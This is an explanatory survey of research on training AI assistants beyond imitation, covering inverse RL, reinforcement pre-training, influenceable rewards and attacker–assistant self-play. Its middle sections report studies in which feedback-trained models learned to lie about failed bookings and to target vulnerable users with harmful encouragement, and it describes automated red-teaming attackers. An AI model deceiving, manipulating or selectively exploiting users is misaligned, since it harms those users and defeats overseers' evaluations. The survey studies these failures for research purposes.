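*Beyond Imitation* makes the stronger claim that ordinary fine-tuning already learns a reward for each token. The argument uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. It uses the "soft" version, in which the best policy maximises reward plus an entropy bonus.

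A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Treat the logit as an action value $Q(s,a)$, and define

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$. Inverse soft Q-learning, the method that Li and colleagues start from, chooses $Q$ to maximise the demonstrator's total reward minus $V(s_0)$. Over an answer of $H$ tokens, this is

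$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This follows from replacing each $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)$. All the values of $V$ then cancel except the last, which is zero because the answer has ended, leaving the fine-tuning objective. The proof requires deterministic transitions, no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. Transitions are deterministic within a single answer, but not once a user's reply comes between two of the assistant's tokens.

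The demonstrations only partly determine this reward. Adding 5 to all the logits in one state leaves the policy and the fine-tuning loss unchanged, but it raises $V$ there by 5, which lowers the reward for the token before and raises the reward for the token after. The loss therefore determines the difference in total reward between two complete answers to a prompt, which equals the difference in their log-probabilities, but not how credit is divided among the tokens. Optimising this reward with an entropy bonus returns the clone, and optimising it without one returns the clone's most probable answer, as with the 60:40 split. The equivalence holds, but the recovered reward contains no information about good answers that the clone lacked.

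To get an improvement, Li and colleagues bring in a second model, a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. Their reward for each token is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s),$$

which is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. If an answer rose from 50 to 60 per cent, its reward is $\log1.2\approx0.18$, and further training pushes it up again. In effect, the method extrapolates the direction in which fine-tuning was already going. It also largely removes the bias towards short answers, since both models penalise length.

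They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 demonstrations and then applied a policy gradient with this reward on the same prompts. The resulting models beat the fine-tuned ones in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons. In one example, they changed a correct overtime calculation from $5\times1.2$ to $5\times2.2$, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. These are good results for a method that uses no new data, though a language model judged the comparisons. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, because it subtracts up to $2H$ times the largest error in the reward for any token. With $H=500$ tokens, an error of 0.01 per token could cancel a gain of 10.

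### Learning a reward by comparing demonstrations with samples

Inverse reinforcement learning can add something if the reward comes from a separate, simpler model. The usual approach trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. With equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier's log-odds that an answer $y$ is a demonstration are $\log(p(y)/\pi(y))$, and their average over the model's answers is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$. A classifier can therefore estimate the reversed divergence from samples alone. Sun and van der Schaar note that such methods commonly assume the learner can try actions in its environment. This is easy for single answers, because the environment only appends tokens.

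Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, build on earlier work, including a 2024 study in which Wulfmeier and colleagues examined inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative to maximum likelihood. Their classifier estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration from only eight features, among them the answer's length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, and they refit the classifier as the policy changes.

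They trained a model of three billion parameters on answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults and for children, and measured how often a judge preferred the result to the original model:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The learned reward did better than cloning with few demonstrations and worse with many, as one would expect if eight features are quick to learn but leave out much of what makes an answer good. Combining the two worked best each time, although with 500 demonstrations it was hardly better than the learned reward alone.

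The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from another model, so the improvement is not due only to the demonstrations. But simply maximising the average of the two scores after fine-tuning reduced the win rate with 4,000 demonstrations to 73.8 per cent. The demonstrations were therefore useful for finding out how much of each feature a good answer has.

### Reinforcement learning on pre-training text

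Developers usually use behaviour cloning for pre-training and reinforcement learning for RLHF, but the same text can be used for either method. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced *reinforcement pre-training*, in which a model receives the beginning of a text, reasons in writing, and then predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the actual continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

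Despite its name, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* started from a finished reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. It trained the model to predict the next token in 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to guess. On held-out text of the same kind, the starting model's ordinary predictions were correct 41.6 per cent of the time on the easiest of three test sets and 20.4 per cent on the hardest. After training, the model reasoned before each prediction and scored 45.1 and 23.8 per cent. The starting model scored only 3.3 per cent on the easiest set when it had to reason first, so a large part of the training went into making reasoning usable for this task.

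This method requires far more computation than ordinary pre-training. For each token, the model writes eight attempts of up to about 8,000 tokens, whereas ordinary pre-training processes the token once.

The objective also differs from that of cloning, as in the 60:40 example. If one word follows a text 60 per cent of the time and another follows it 40 per cent of the time, always guessing the first earns an average reward of 0.6, while guessing in proportion earns $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. Reinforcement pre-training therefore rewards a model for finding the most likely continuation, not for reproducing how people vary. A model trained this way should be a poorer simulator of users, however good its predictions are.

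*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses whole sentences and more typical sources, including Wikipedia, arXiv and online conversations. The model predicts a sentence, and another language model judges whether it has the same meaning as the real one. In a second task, the model fills in a missing sentence from the text on both sides. The base models could not follow the instructions for these tasks, so the researchers had to fine-tune them first. This put a cloning stage before the reinforcement learning on pre-training text.

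For a base model with four billion parameters, the new stage raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 31.3 to 39.4 per cent, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.8 to 80.8 per cent. A Llama model gained nothing on MMLU. The gains are measured against the fine-tuned model before this stage, so they could come partly from the extra text and computation as well as from reinforcement learning.

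### Staying close to the starting model

Li and colleagues justify their method partly on the grounds that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its original distribution and so helps it generalise. They cite 2025 work by Chu, Lai, Shenfeld and their respective colleagues for the view that fine-tuning instead tends to make a model memorise surface features.

A small example shows how cloning can move a model further from its starting point than training on its own correct answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 50 per cent of the time, correctly in a second wording 30 per cent of the time, and wrongly the other 20 per cent. The demonstrator always uses the second wording, so a perfect clone does too, and $\mathrm{KL}(\text{clone}\,\|\,\text{start})=\log(1/0.3)\approx1.20$. If the model instead retrains on its own correct answers, it uses the two wordings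 62.5 and 37.5 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the starting model is then $\log(1/0.8)\approx0.22$, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. Both trained models are always right, but the clone has also adopted the demonstrator's wording.

Dong and colleagues report a case in which learning someone else's wording sharply lowered a reasoning model's score. The model initially scored 51.2 per cent on 200 test questions with checkable answers. After ordinary next-token training on the mathematics solutions, its score fell to 10.7 per cent, and a short run of reinforcement learning on other questions raised it only to 13.0. After reinforcement pre-training on the same solutions, it scored 56.3 per cent, rising to 58.3 with the further reinforcement learning. The published solutions presumably contain none of the long trial and error that the model relied on, so cloning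 them would teach it to stop reasoning in that way. This is an unusually bad case for cloning, and it is weak evidence about demonstrations that match the model's habits.

The example also suggests that the size of the divergence depends on who wrote the training text, not on the cloning loss. Retraining on the model's own correct answers uses that same loss and has the smaller divergence.

### Why online training helps

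Preference training allows a cleaner comparison, because DPO can use either recorded answers or the model's own. Swamy and colleagues begin with a theorem that makes the usual advantage of online training puzzling. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and training solves every step perfectly, then fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning on it gives the same set of best policies as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. (The version with a reference policy also assumes realisability.) The answers generated during online training add no new human judgements, because the reward model that labels them learned from the old comparisons.

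Even in this ideal case, the theorem allows the two procedures to end up at different policies when the comparisons leave out some answers, because the set then contains many policies.

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models to summarise posts. Offline DPO used recorded comparisons. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Both versions used the same starting model, optimiser and settings, and the reward model learned from the same recorded comparisons. GPT-4o still judged the online version clearly better. Online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without further human data.

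They then tried to rule out explanations:

- Better control of the distance from the reference policy cannot be the whole story, because both versions used the same penalty.
- If extra samples simply made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped further. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts made almost no difference.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But the gain over offline DPO persisted when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.
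- Reward models did generalise better than the rewards implicit in DPO policies. They were already more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, though, so this result needs an explanation itself.

The favoured explanation is that judging is simpler than writing. In a maze, for example, a learner can work out what counts as success from some examples of routes that reach the exit without going through a wall, but to learn the policy directly it needs to know which way to turn at every point. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will be nearly right when a policy fitted to the same comparisons is not. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a better policy, searching only among those that are optimal for some simple reward.

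In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a larger one was no better. One would expect this if judging summaries takes little capacity. They say only that they found the least evidence against this hypothesis, and their experiments cover one task with fairly small models.

The explanation also implies that online training should not help when the reward is as complicated as the policy. Wiliński and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since their simple reward beat cloning only when demonstrations were scarce.

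## Users who depart from the recorded behaviour

Liu and colleagues hold the user's policy fixed through all three stages of training. In practice, people send an assistant messages that nobody in its training data sent, so it has no recorded reply to copy. Even if the user's policy is fixed, the user still reacts to what the assistant writes, so an assistant trained to earn reward can do so by changing what the user believes or wants.

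### Value gap and regret gap

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that recommends an action to each of several players, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns by copying an expert, such as an earlier version of the app. The learner's policy is $\sigma$ and the expert's is $\sigma_E$. $J_i(\sigma)$ is player $i$'s expected return if everyone follows the recommendations, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ is the player's expected return if they follow a deviation $\phi_i$ while everyone else obeys.

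The *value gap* is the largest loss that any player suffers from the change of mediator if everyone obeys:

$$\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The *regret* of a policy is the most that any player can gain by disobeying it, and the *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the expert's:

$$\mathcal R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big],\qquad \text{regret gap}=\mathcal R(\sigma)-\mathcal R(\sigma_E).$$

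Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old app and the new one both recommend a route that takes a driver 30 minutes. The driver could have arrived in 28 minutes by ignoring the old app, but can arrive in 20 by ignoring the new one, because the new app reroutes the other drivers differently once somebody leaves the recommended route. If nobody can gain more than this driver, and the other drivers' times are also unchanged, the value gap is zero and the regret gap is $10-2=8$ minutes.

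Tang and colleagues split the gain from disobeying the learner into three terms:

$$J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)=\underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)}_{\text{learner against expert, after the deviation}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain from disobeying the expert}}+\underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{ordinary loss from imitation}}.$$

For the driver, the three terms are 8, 2 and 0 minutes. Cloning reduces the ordinary loss from imitation, but the learner cannot change the gain from disobeying the expert. The remaining term depends on what the expert would have recommended after a driver deviated, which demonstrations with obedient drivers do not show.

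### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be large even when the learner copies every recorded recommendation exactly. In their game, two players choose among actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, and always receive the same reward as each other.

1. At the start, the expert and the learner both recommend $a$ to both players. If the players obey, they follow a path on which every reward is 0.
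2. If player 1 chooses $b$ instead, the game moves to a state that never appears in the demonstrations.
3. In that state, the expert would recommend $c$ to both players, and player 1 could gain nothing by disobeying. The learner recommends $a$ to both.
4. Player 1 chooses $b$ again, while player 2 obeys the learner and chooses $a$. This leads to a path with rewards of 1 that add up to $H-2$.

The learner matches the expert in every state that obedient players visit, so the value gap is zero whatever the rewards are. The expert's regret is also zero, so the regret gap is $H-2$, which is 8 in a 10-step game and 98 in a 100-step game. More demonstrations would not reduce the regret gap, because none would include the state where the two policies differ.

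Since the players share their reward, both benefit when player 1 ignores the recommendations. So a large regret gap means that some player has a strong reason to ignore the recommendations, but doing so may or may not hurt the others.

With a single agent, the two gaps are always equal. A deviation is another policy in the same environment, so the regret of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Subtracting the expert's regret cancels $J(\pi^*)$. Liu and colleagues fix the user, which reduces the assistant's problem to this single-agent case, so the framework cannot represent the difference between the gaps unless the user can deviate.

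### An assistant cloned from cooperative users

Suppose a shop clones an assistant from conversations between customers and its staff. In every conversation, a customer reports a broken cup, the staff refund £20 and the customer says thank you. No customer asks for more, but the staff would have refused if one had. The clone matches the record perfectly. If it also pays another £20 whenever a customer complains that the refund is too small, a customer who complains ten times gains an extra £200. The value gap is zero, but the regret gap, counting only the customer's deviations, grows with the length of the conversation.

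The theorem does not constrain what the learner does in states missing from the record. A pre-trained model would probably do better than the worst case, because its training data includes many refusals. The theorem proves only that the recorded conversations cannot rule out bad behaviour in those states, so any protection has to come from how the model generalises or from other training.

There is also a difference in who controls what. Tang and colleagues' mediator recommends actions to all the players, while an assistant chooses only its own. The main difficulty still carries over. Write $\pi_E^2$ for the recorded staff's policy, $\hat\pi^2$ for the clone's and $\phi$ for the policy of a customer who deviates. The customer's advantage from facing the clone instead of the staff is

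$$R^1(\phi,\hat\pi^2)-R^1(\phi,\pi_E^2),$$

and computing it requires knowing how the staff would have replied to a message they never received.

The purpose of the measure applies less well to assistants. A mediator fails if players have reason to disobey it, but an assistant does not need its users to behave like earlier ones. Someone who finds a better way to ask for help has a reason to depart from the recorded behaviour, and the developer should welcome that. A more useful measure would be how much worse the assistant does by its *own* reward than the demonstrator would have done with the same unusual user, $R^2(\phi,\pi_E^2)-R^2(\phi,\hat\pi^2)$. In the shop example, this is also £200, because the shop loses what the customer gains.

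### Coverage and queries

One way to control the regret gap is to have demonstrations that cover every state. Tang and colleagues assume that the expert spends at least a share $\beta$ of its time in each state. If the clone's average error in the recorded states is $\varepsilon$, its regret gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon uH}{\beta},$$

where $u$ limits how much one wrong step can change the outcome if the expert's recommendations apply afterwards, much as in DAgger's guarantee. The division by $\beta$ makes this bound very weak for conversations. If a customer can reply in ten different ways at each of five turns, there are 100,000 possible histories at the end, so $\beta$ cannot exceed 1 in 100,000. An average error of 1 per cent, divided by this $\beta$, becomes 1,000.

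The MALICE algorithm removes $\beta$ from the bound by giving more weight to recorded states that a deviating player would reach more often. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a demand for a larger refund, and a determined customer always makes that demand. The reply to it then counts 10,000 times as much as in ordinary cloning. The method still needs at least one such reply in the record, and if there are only a few, the result depends heavily on how good they are.

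The other remedy is to query an expert. BLADES does this by extending DAgger to the states that players reach when they deviate from the learner's recommendations. Both MALICE and BLADES achieve a bound of order $\varepsilon uH$, with $\varepsilon$ measured on those states.

Tang and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner practises in the environment without consulting the expert, has the same dependence on $1/\beta$ as behaviour cloning. Acting in the environment shows the learner where a deviation leads, but not what the expert would have done there.

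Applying BLADES to a chat assistant would mean writing difficult user messages and asking skilled people for the right replies. The algorithm goes through every possible deviation in each round, which is impossible when a deviation can be any text. Developers can cover only the deviations that they think of or that a model trained to play a hostile user finds.

Later theory reaches similar conclusions for players who each have their own policy, a setting closer to a conversation than one with a mediator. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives the first analysis of how much expert data a learner needs to recover a Nash equilibrium in a game with many states. If the learner cannot make queries, the amount unavoidably depends on a "concentrability coefficient", which measures how much more often a deviating player can reach a state than the recorded players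 did. For the demand that appears in one conversation in 10,000, this ratio is 10,000.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that if the largest such coefficient, $C_{\max}$, is infinite, no method that uses only recordings can learn an equilibrium. If $C_{\max}$ is finite, reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations.

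Queries avoid this dependence, but the learner may need many of them. Freihaut and colleagues give one algorithm that needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ and also requires a procedure for computing a player's best response. Another algorithm doesn't require that procedure but needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ queries. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of queries by 16 for the first algorithm and by 256 for the second. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) and Tang and colleagues both attribute the advantage of queries to the learner's ability to ask about states outside the expert's own play.

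All these results on learning equilibria assume that the recorded players are already at an equilibrium. Customers and staff in ordinary conversations may not be, so even a learner with unlimited queries might only copy staff whom a clever customer could exploit.

### Influence as a route to reward

Users who depart from the recorded behaviour break the assumption that the user policy is fixed. The assistant can influence users without breaking this assumption, because a fixed policy can include becoming more trusting after flattery. The assistant's best policy exploits that response like any other feature of the environment.

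*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses a *dynamic-reward* decision process to model how a system's actions can change a person. The process adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the ordinary state and $\theta$, according to $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$, and the person judges the step by a reward $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ that depends on $\theta$. Treating $\theta$ as part of the state would give an ordinary decision process, but designers would still have to decide which version of the person should judge each step.

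In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who values seeing more at +100. If each step counts as Bob judges it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2),$$

which is better than doing nothing, at 0, once there are more than two steps.

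Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For a Bob who starts out uninterested, they give the following results:

| Objective | Who judges | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Influence him, if $H>2$ |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Influence him, even if $H=1$ |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | Do nothing |
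| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, with influence forbidden | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, none of whom may be worse off than with no system | Do nothing |

Five objectives handle this case well, but each has problems in other cases. If Bob starts as a believer, maximising his initial reward means keeping him one and converting him back if he loses interest. A myopic system can prefer clickbait, which people enjoy at first but later resent. Forbidding all influence would prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing much good. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be practical.

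They measure influence against a system that does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy changes how $\theta$ develops compared with this baseline. They prove a result for a simple class of processes in which the person's judgement can change only once and permanently. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, real-time reward creates this incentive over a long enough horizon. Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy, because a short horizon also leaves out delayed harm, as with clickbait.

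Standard RLHF has been compared to final reward, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters the annotator or hides its weaknesses can therefore earn a higher score without being more useful. The comparison is loose, because annotators usually judge a single answer and may not be the people who asked for it. It fits better when developers train directly on users' ratings.

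### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model towards its highest-rated replies and away from its lowest-rated ones. The simulated users did not learn, so the assumption of a fixed user policy held exactly.

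The experiments used about 128,000 starting conversations in four settings, each with one or two replies from the assistant. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it reported the error, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. This deception depends on the user not seeing the error, which they would see in Liu and colleagues' perfect-information game.

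In the other settings, the model learned to encourage users who wanted support for harmful habits, play down the risks of actions such as gambling, and agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the most worrying result, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them such encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

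A small calculation shows why. Suppose that vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90 per cent of the time and of sound advice 40 per cent, while other users approve of encouragement 10 per cent of the time and of sound advice 80 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Average approval with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Give everyone sound advice | 79.2% |
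| Encourage only vulnerable users | 80.2% |

Targeting raises approval by only one percentage point overall, but more than doubles it among the users it harms. In RLHF's exact solution, the best answer to a prompt depends on the rewards for that prompt and not on how common the prompt is. If the text reveals that a user is vulnerable, the optimal reply is the same whether such users are 2 per cent of the population or 0.02 per cent, although the model may learn it more slowly when they are rarer because they supply fewer samples. If the model could not tell users apart, sound advice would easily earn the higher reward. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators, who are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them individually.

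Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations often reduced the problem, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from booking, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and showed none when 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable. A test that averages over ordinary prompts will miss behaviour that only a few users trigger.

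The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. Their results show that models can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how many real people would respond this way. The prompts also described vulnerable users as gullible, although the effect remained when the researchers removed this cue. As evidence from real people, they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators on factual and coding questions.

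The experiments also do not settle Carroll and colleagues' prediction about long horizons. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two steps.

### Users who cannot react

An assistant cannot learn to manipulate a user who never responds to it. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents with such users, for practical reasons, in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the team's simulated 3D playhouse, a "setter" gives instructions or asks questions, and a "solver" follows the instructions or answers the questions. An agent first cloned human solvers. People then watched recorded episodes and marked more than five million moments of progress or error, and the team fitted a reward model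 to these marks.

Reinforcement learning with live human setters would have needed too many episodes. The team instead restored the starting position of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's behaviour step by step while the agent acted freely. In terms of the two-player game, the setter's policy did not depend on the agent's actions.

This makes clarifying questions useless to the agent, because if it asks which ball the setter wants, the recording continues as if nobody had asked. In the egg example, this is the case $q=0$, where asking loses 0.2 and never helps. The reward model could still score a question highly whatever its result, because the annotators' instructions listed "The white or the red one?" as a relevant question that deserved a positive mark. But the agent could not learn from replay whether asking led to a better result.

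The method nevertheless worked well with people who could react. In live five-minute sessions, the agent trained by cloning and reinforcement learning succeeded 89 per cent of the time. This was about 93 per cent of the human success rate and significantly higher than the rate for the agent trained only by cloning. Most of the instructions, such as putting one object next to another, needed no discussion.

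The gains were larger for movement than for language. Unresponsive setters may be part of the reason, but the team also gave reinforcement learning much less weight for language (0.1) than for movement (0.5).

The team also tried replacing the recordings with a setter cloned from human play, which could respond to the solver but whose policy stayed fixed while the solver learned. The resulting agents did as well as the replay-trained ones in live sessions and on an easier set of scenarios, but significantly worse on 162 scenarios taken from episodes in which people were trying to challenge the agent. This may be because the cloned setter mostly gave typical instructions, while the recordings preserved people's unusual ones.

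## Training both sides of the conversation

The cloned setter in DeepMind's playhouse stayed the same while the solver learned, so it never got better at finding the solver's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues propose letting both players learn. For safety training, they suggest a zero-sum game in which a second language model plays a hostile user. For everyday help, they suggest a game in which the user and assistant share one reward. They expect training to approach a Nash equilibrium in both games, but how useful an equilibrium is depends on how the two players' rewards are related.

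### An attacker that learns

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, tested the zero-sum game. An attacker model $\mu$ writes a prompt $x$, the assistant $\pi$ answers with $y$, and a classifier estimates the probability $r(x,y)$ that the answer is safe. The assistant tries to raise, and the attacker to lower, the quantity

$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-D(x)\Big],$$

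where $D(x)$ is larger the less $x$ resembles earlier prompts in wording and meaning. The assistant has no control over $D$, so this term only gives the attacker a reason to look for new weaknesses. The two models train in alternation with PPO, and a KL penalty keeps each close to its own previous version.

The figures below give the percentage of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer on four test sets:

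| Training of the assistant | Red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Unfamiliar kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 30.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| RLHF on fixed prompts | 10.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| Game without $D$ | 9.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| Game with $D$ | 4.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

Most of the improvement over RLHF came from the diversity term. Without it, the attacker found one effective pattern and repeated it, so the assistant learned little.

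Zheng and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the two policies are within order $1/\sqrt T$ of an equilibrium, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. They call their assumptions mild in the abstract of the 2025 version, but the proof covers a different procedure from the one they ran. It assumes that every round finds the exact optimum and that both players start by choosing uniformly among all texts, whereas the real assistant started from a fine-tuned model. The guarantee also applies to the average of all $T$ versions of each player, while the experiments used the last version. This difference matters in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where players who keep countering each other's latest habit can cycle forever and only their average play approaches the equal mix. *DACE* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety games, where attackers narrow to a few successful kinds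 of prompt and assistants forget how to handle earlier ones.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, study a game between an attacker and an assistant in which a judge scores each answer between −1 and 1 and gives a plain refusal 0. They prove that at an exact equilibrium, the assistant's expected score is at least 0 on every prompt. The assistant can secure 0 by refusing everything, so its overall expected score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative expected score, the attacker would do better by sending only that prompt, and the policies would not be in equilibrium. Cloning does not give this guarantee against users who depart from the recorded behaviour, as the regret gap showed.

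The guarantee has two weaknesses. It covers only the judge's scores, so it does not rule out unsafe answers that the judge misses. It also permits a useless assistant. If no answer to some prompt scores higher than a refusal, the attacker can send only that prompt and the assistant can refuse everything, and neither can gain by changing policy alone. Liu, Jiang and colleagues avoid this outcome in practice by having the attacker rewrite harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and by penalising the assistant for refusing the harmless ones. Their system, Self-RedTeam, uses one model for both roles. They report that it reduced successful attacks by up to 95 per cent on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

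In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training should not be zero-sum. An attacker that wins whenever the assistant does badly can win by making the assistant write gibberish, which is much easier than finding a real weakness. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the assistant complies, and on a harmless one only if the assistant avoids answering. They also use separate models for the attacker and the assistant, because a model that is good at writing attacks is unsafe as an assistant.

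They observe that the assistant's best answer to a prompt does not depend on the attacker's policy, since each prompt poses a separate problem, as in RLHF's exact solution. With unlimited training on every possible prompt, then, the attacker would be unnecessary. In practice, an attacker directs a limited amount of training towards the prompts that need it. Experiments with a Qwen model of seven billion parameters indicate how much this helps. The figures are again percentages of successful attacks:

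| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers singly | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame, latest models write the training text | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker halved the successful attacks on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Replacing AdvGame's judge, which compares two answers, with one that scores each answer separately had a larger effect, tripling the successful attacks on HarmBench. Results worsened most when the latest versions of both models, rather than running averages of recent versions, wrote the training text. This averaging loosely resembles that in Zheng and colleagues' proof, but it is over the networks' parameters instead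 of their policies.

As the models became safer, they also complied with fewer harmless WildJailbreak requests. The Qwen model's compliance rate fell from 100 to 94.4 per cent, and a Llama model's fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. On a second test of harmless requests, the Llama model's compliance rose slightly, so the effect depends on the test.

### A user with a hidden goal

Most users are not attackers. In the egg example, the user and the assistant both want the right cooking time, but only the user knows how they want the yolk. An *assistance game* describes this situation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

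At the start of the game, chance selects a goal $\theta$, which the human sees and the assistant does not. The human follows a policy $\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$. The assistant follows $\pi_R(a^R\mid h)$, where $h$ is the history of states and actions so far. Both receive the same reward, so together they maximise

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\Big],$$

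where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the human's policy fixed, the assistant faces the same kind of partially observable process as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' REVOIR. If the human can learn too, they may also choose actions that make their goal easier to infer.

In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's goal, $\theta$, rather than on someone's opinion of the answer, as in RLHF. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, the assistant earned good ratings by lying about a failed booking. If the reward had depended on whether the user had a ticket, the lie would have earned no reward. But the definition of an assistance game keeps $\theta$ constant, so it does not cover an assistant that changes what the user wants.

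Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a version of the building game Minecraft. The human has a house in mind, and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

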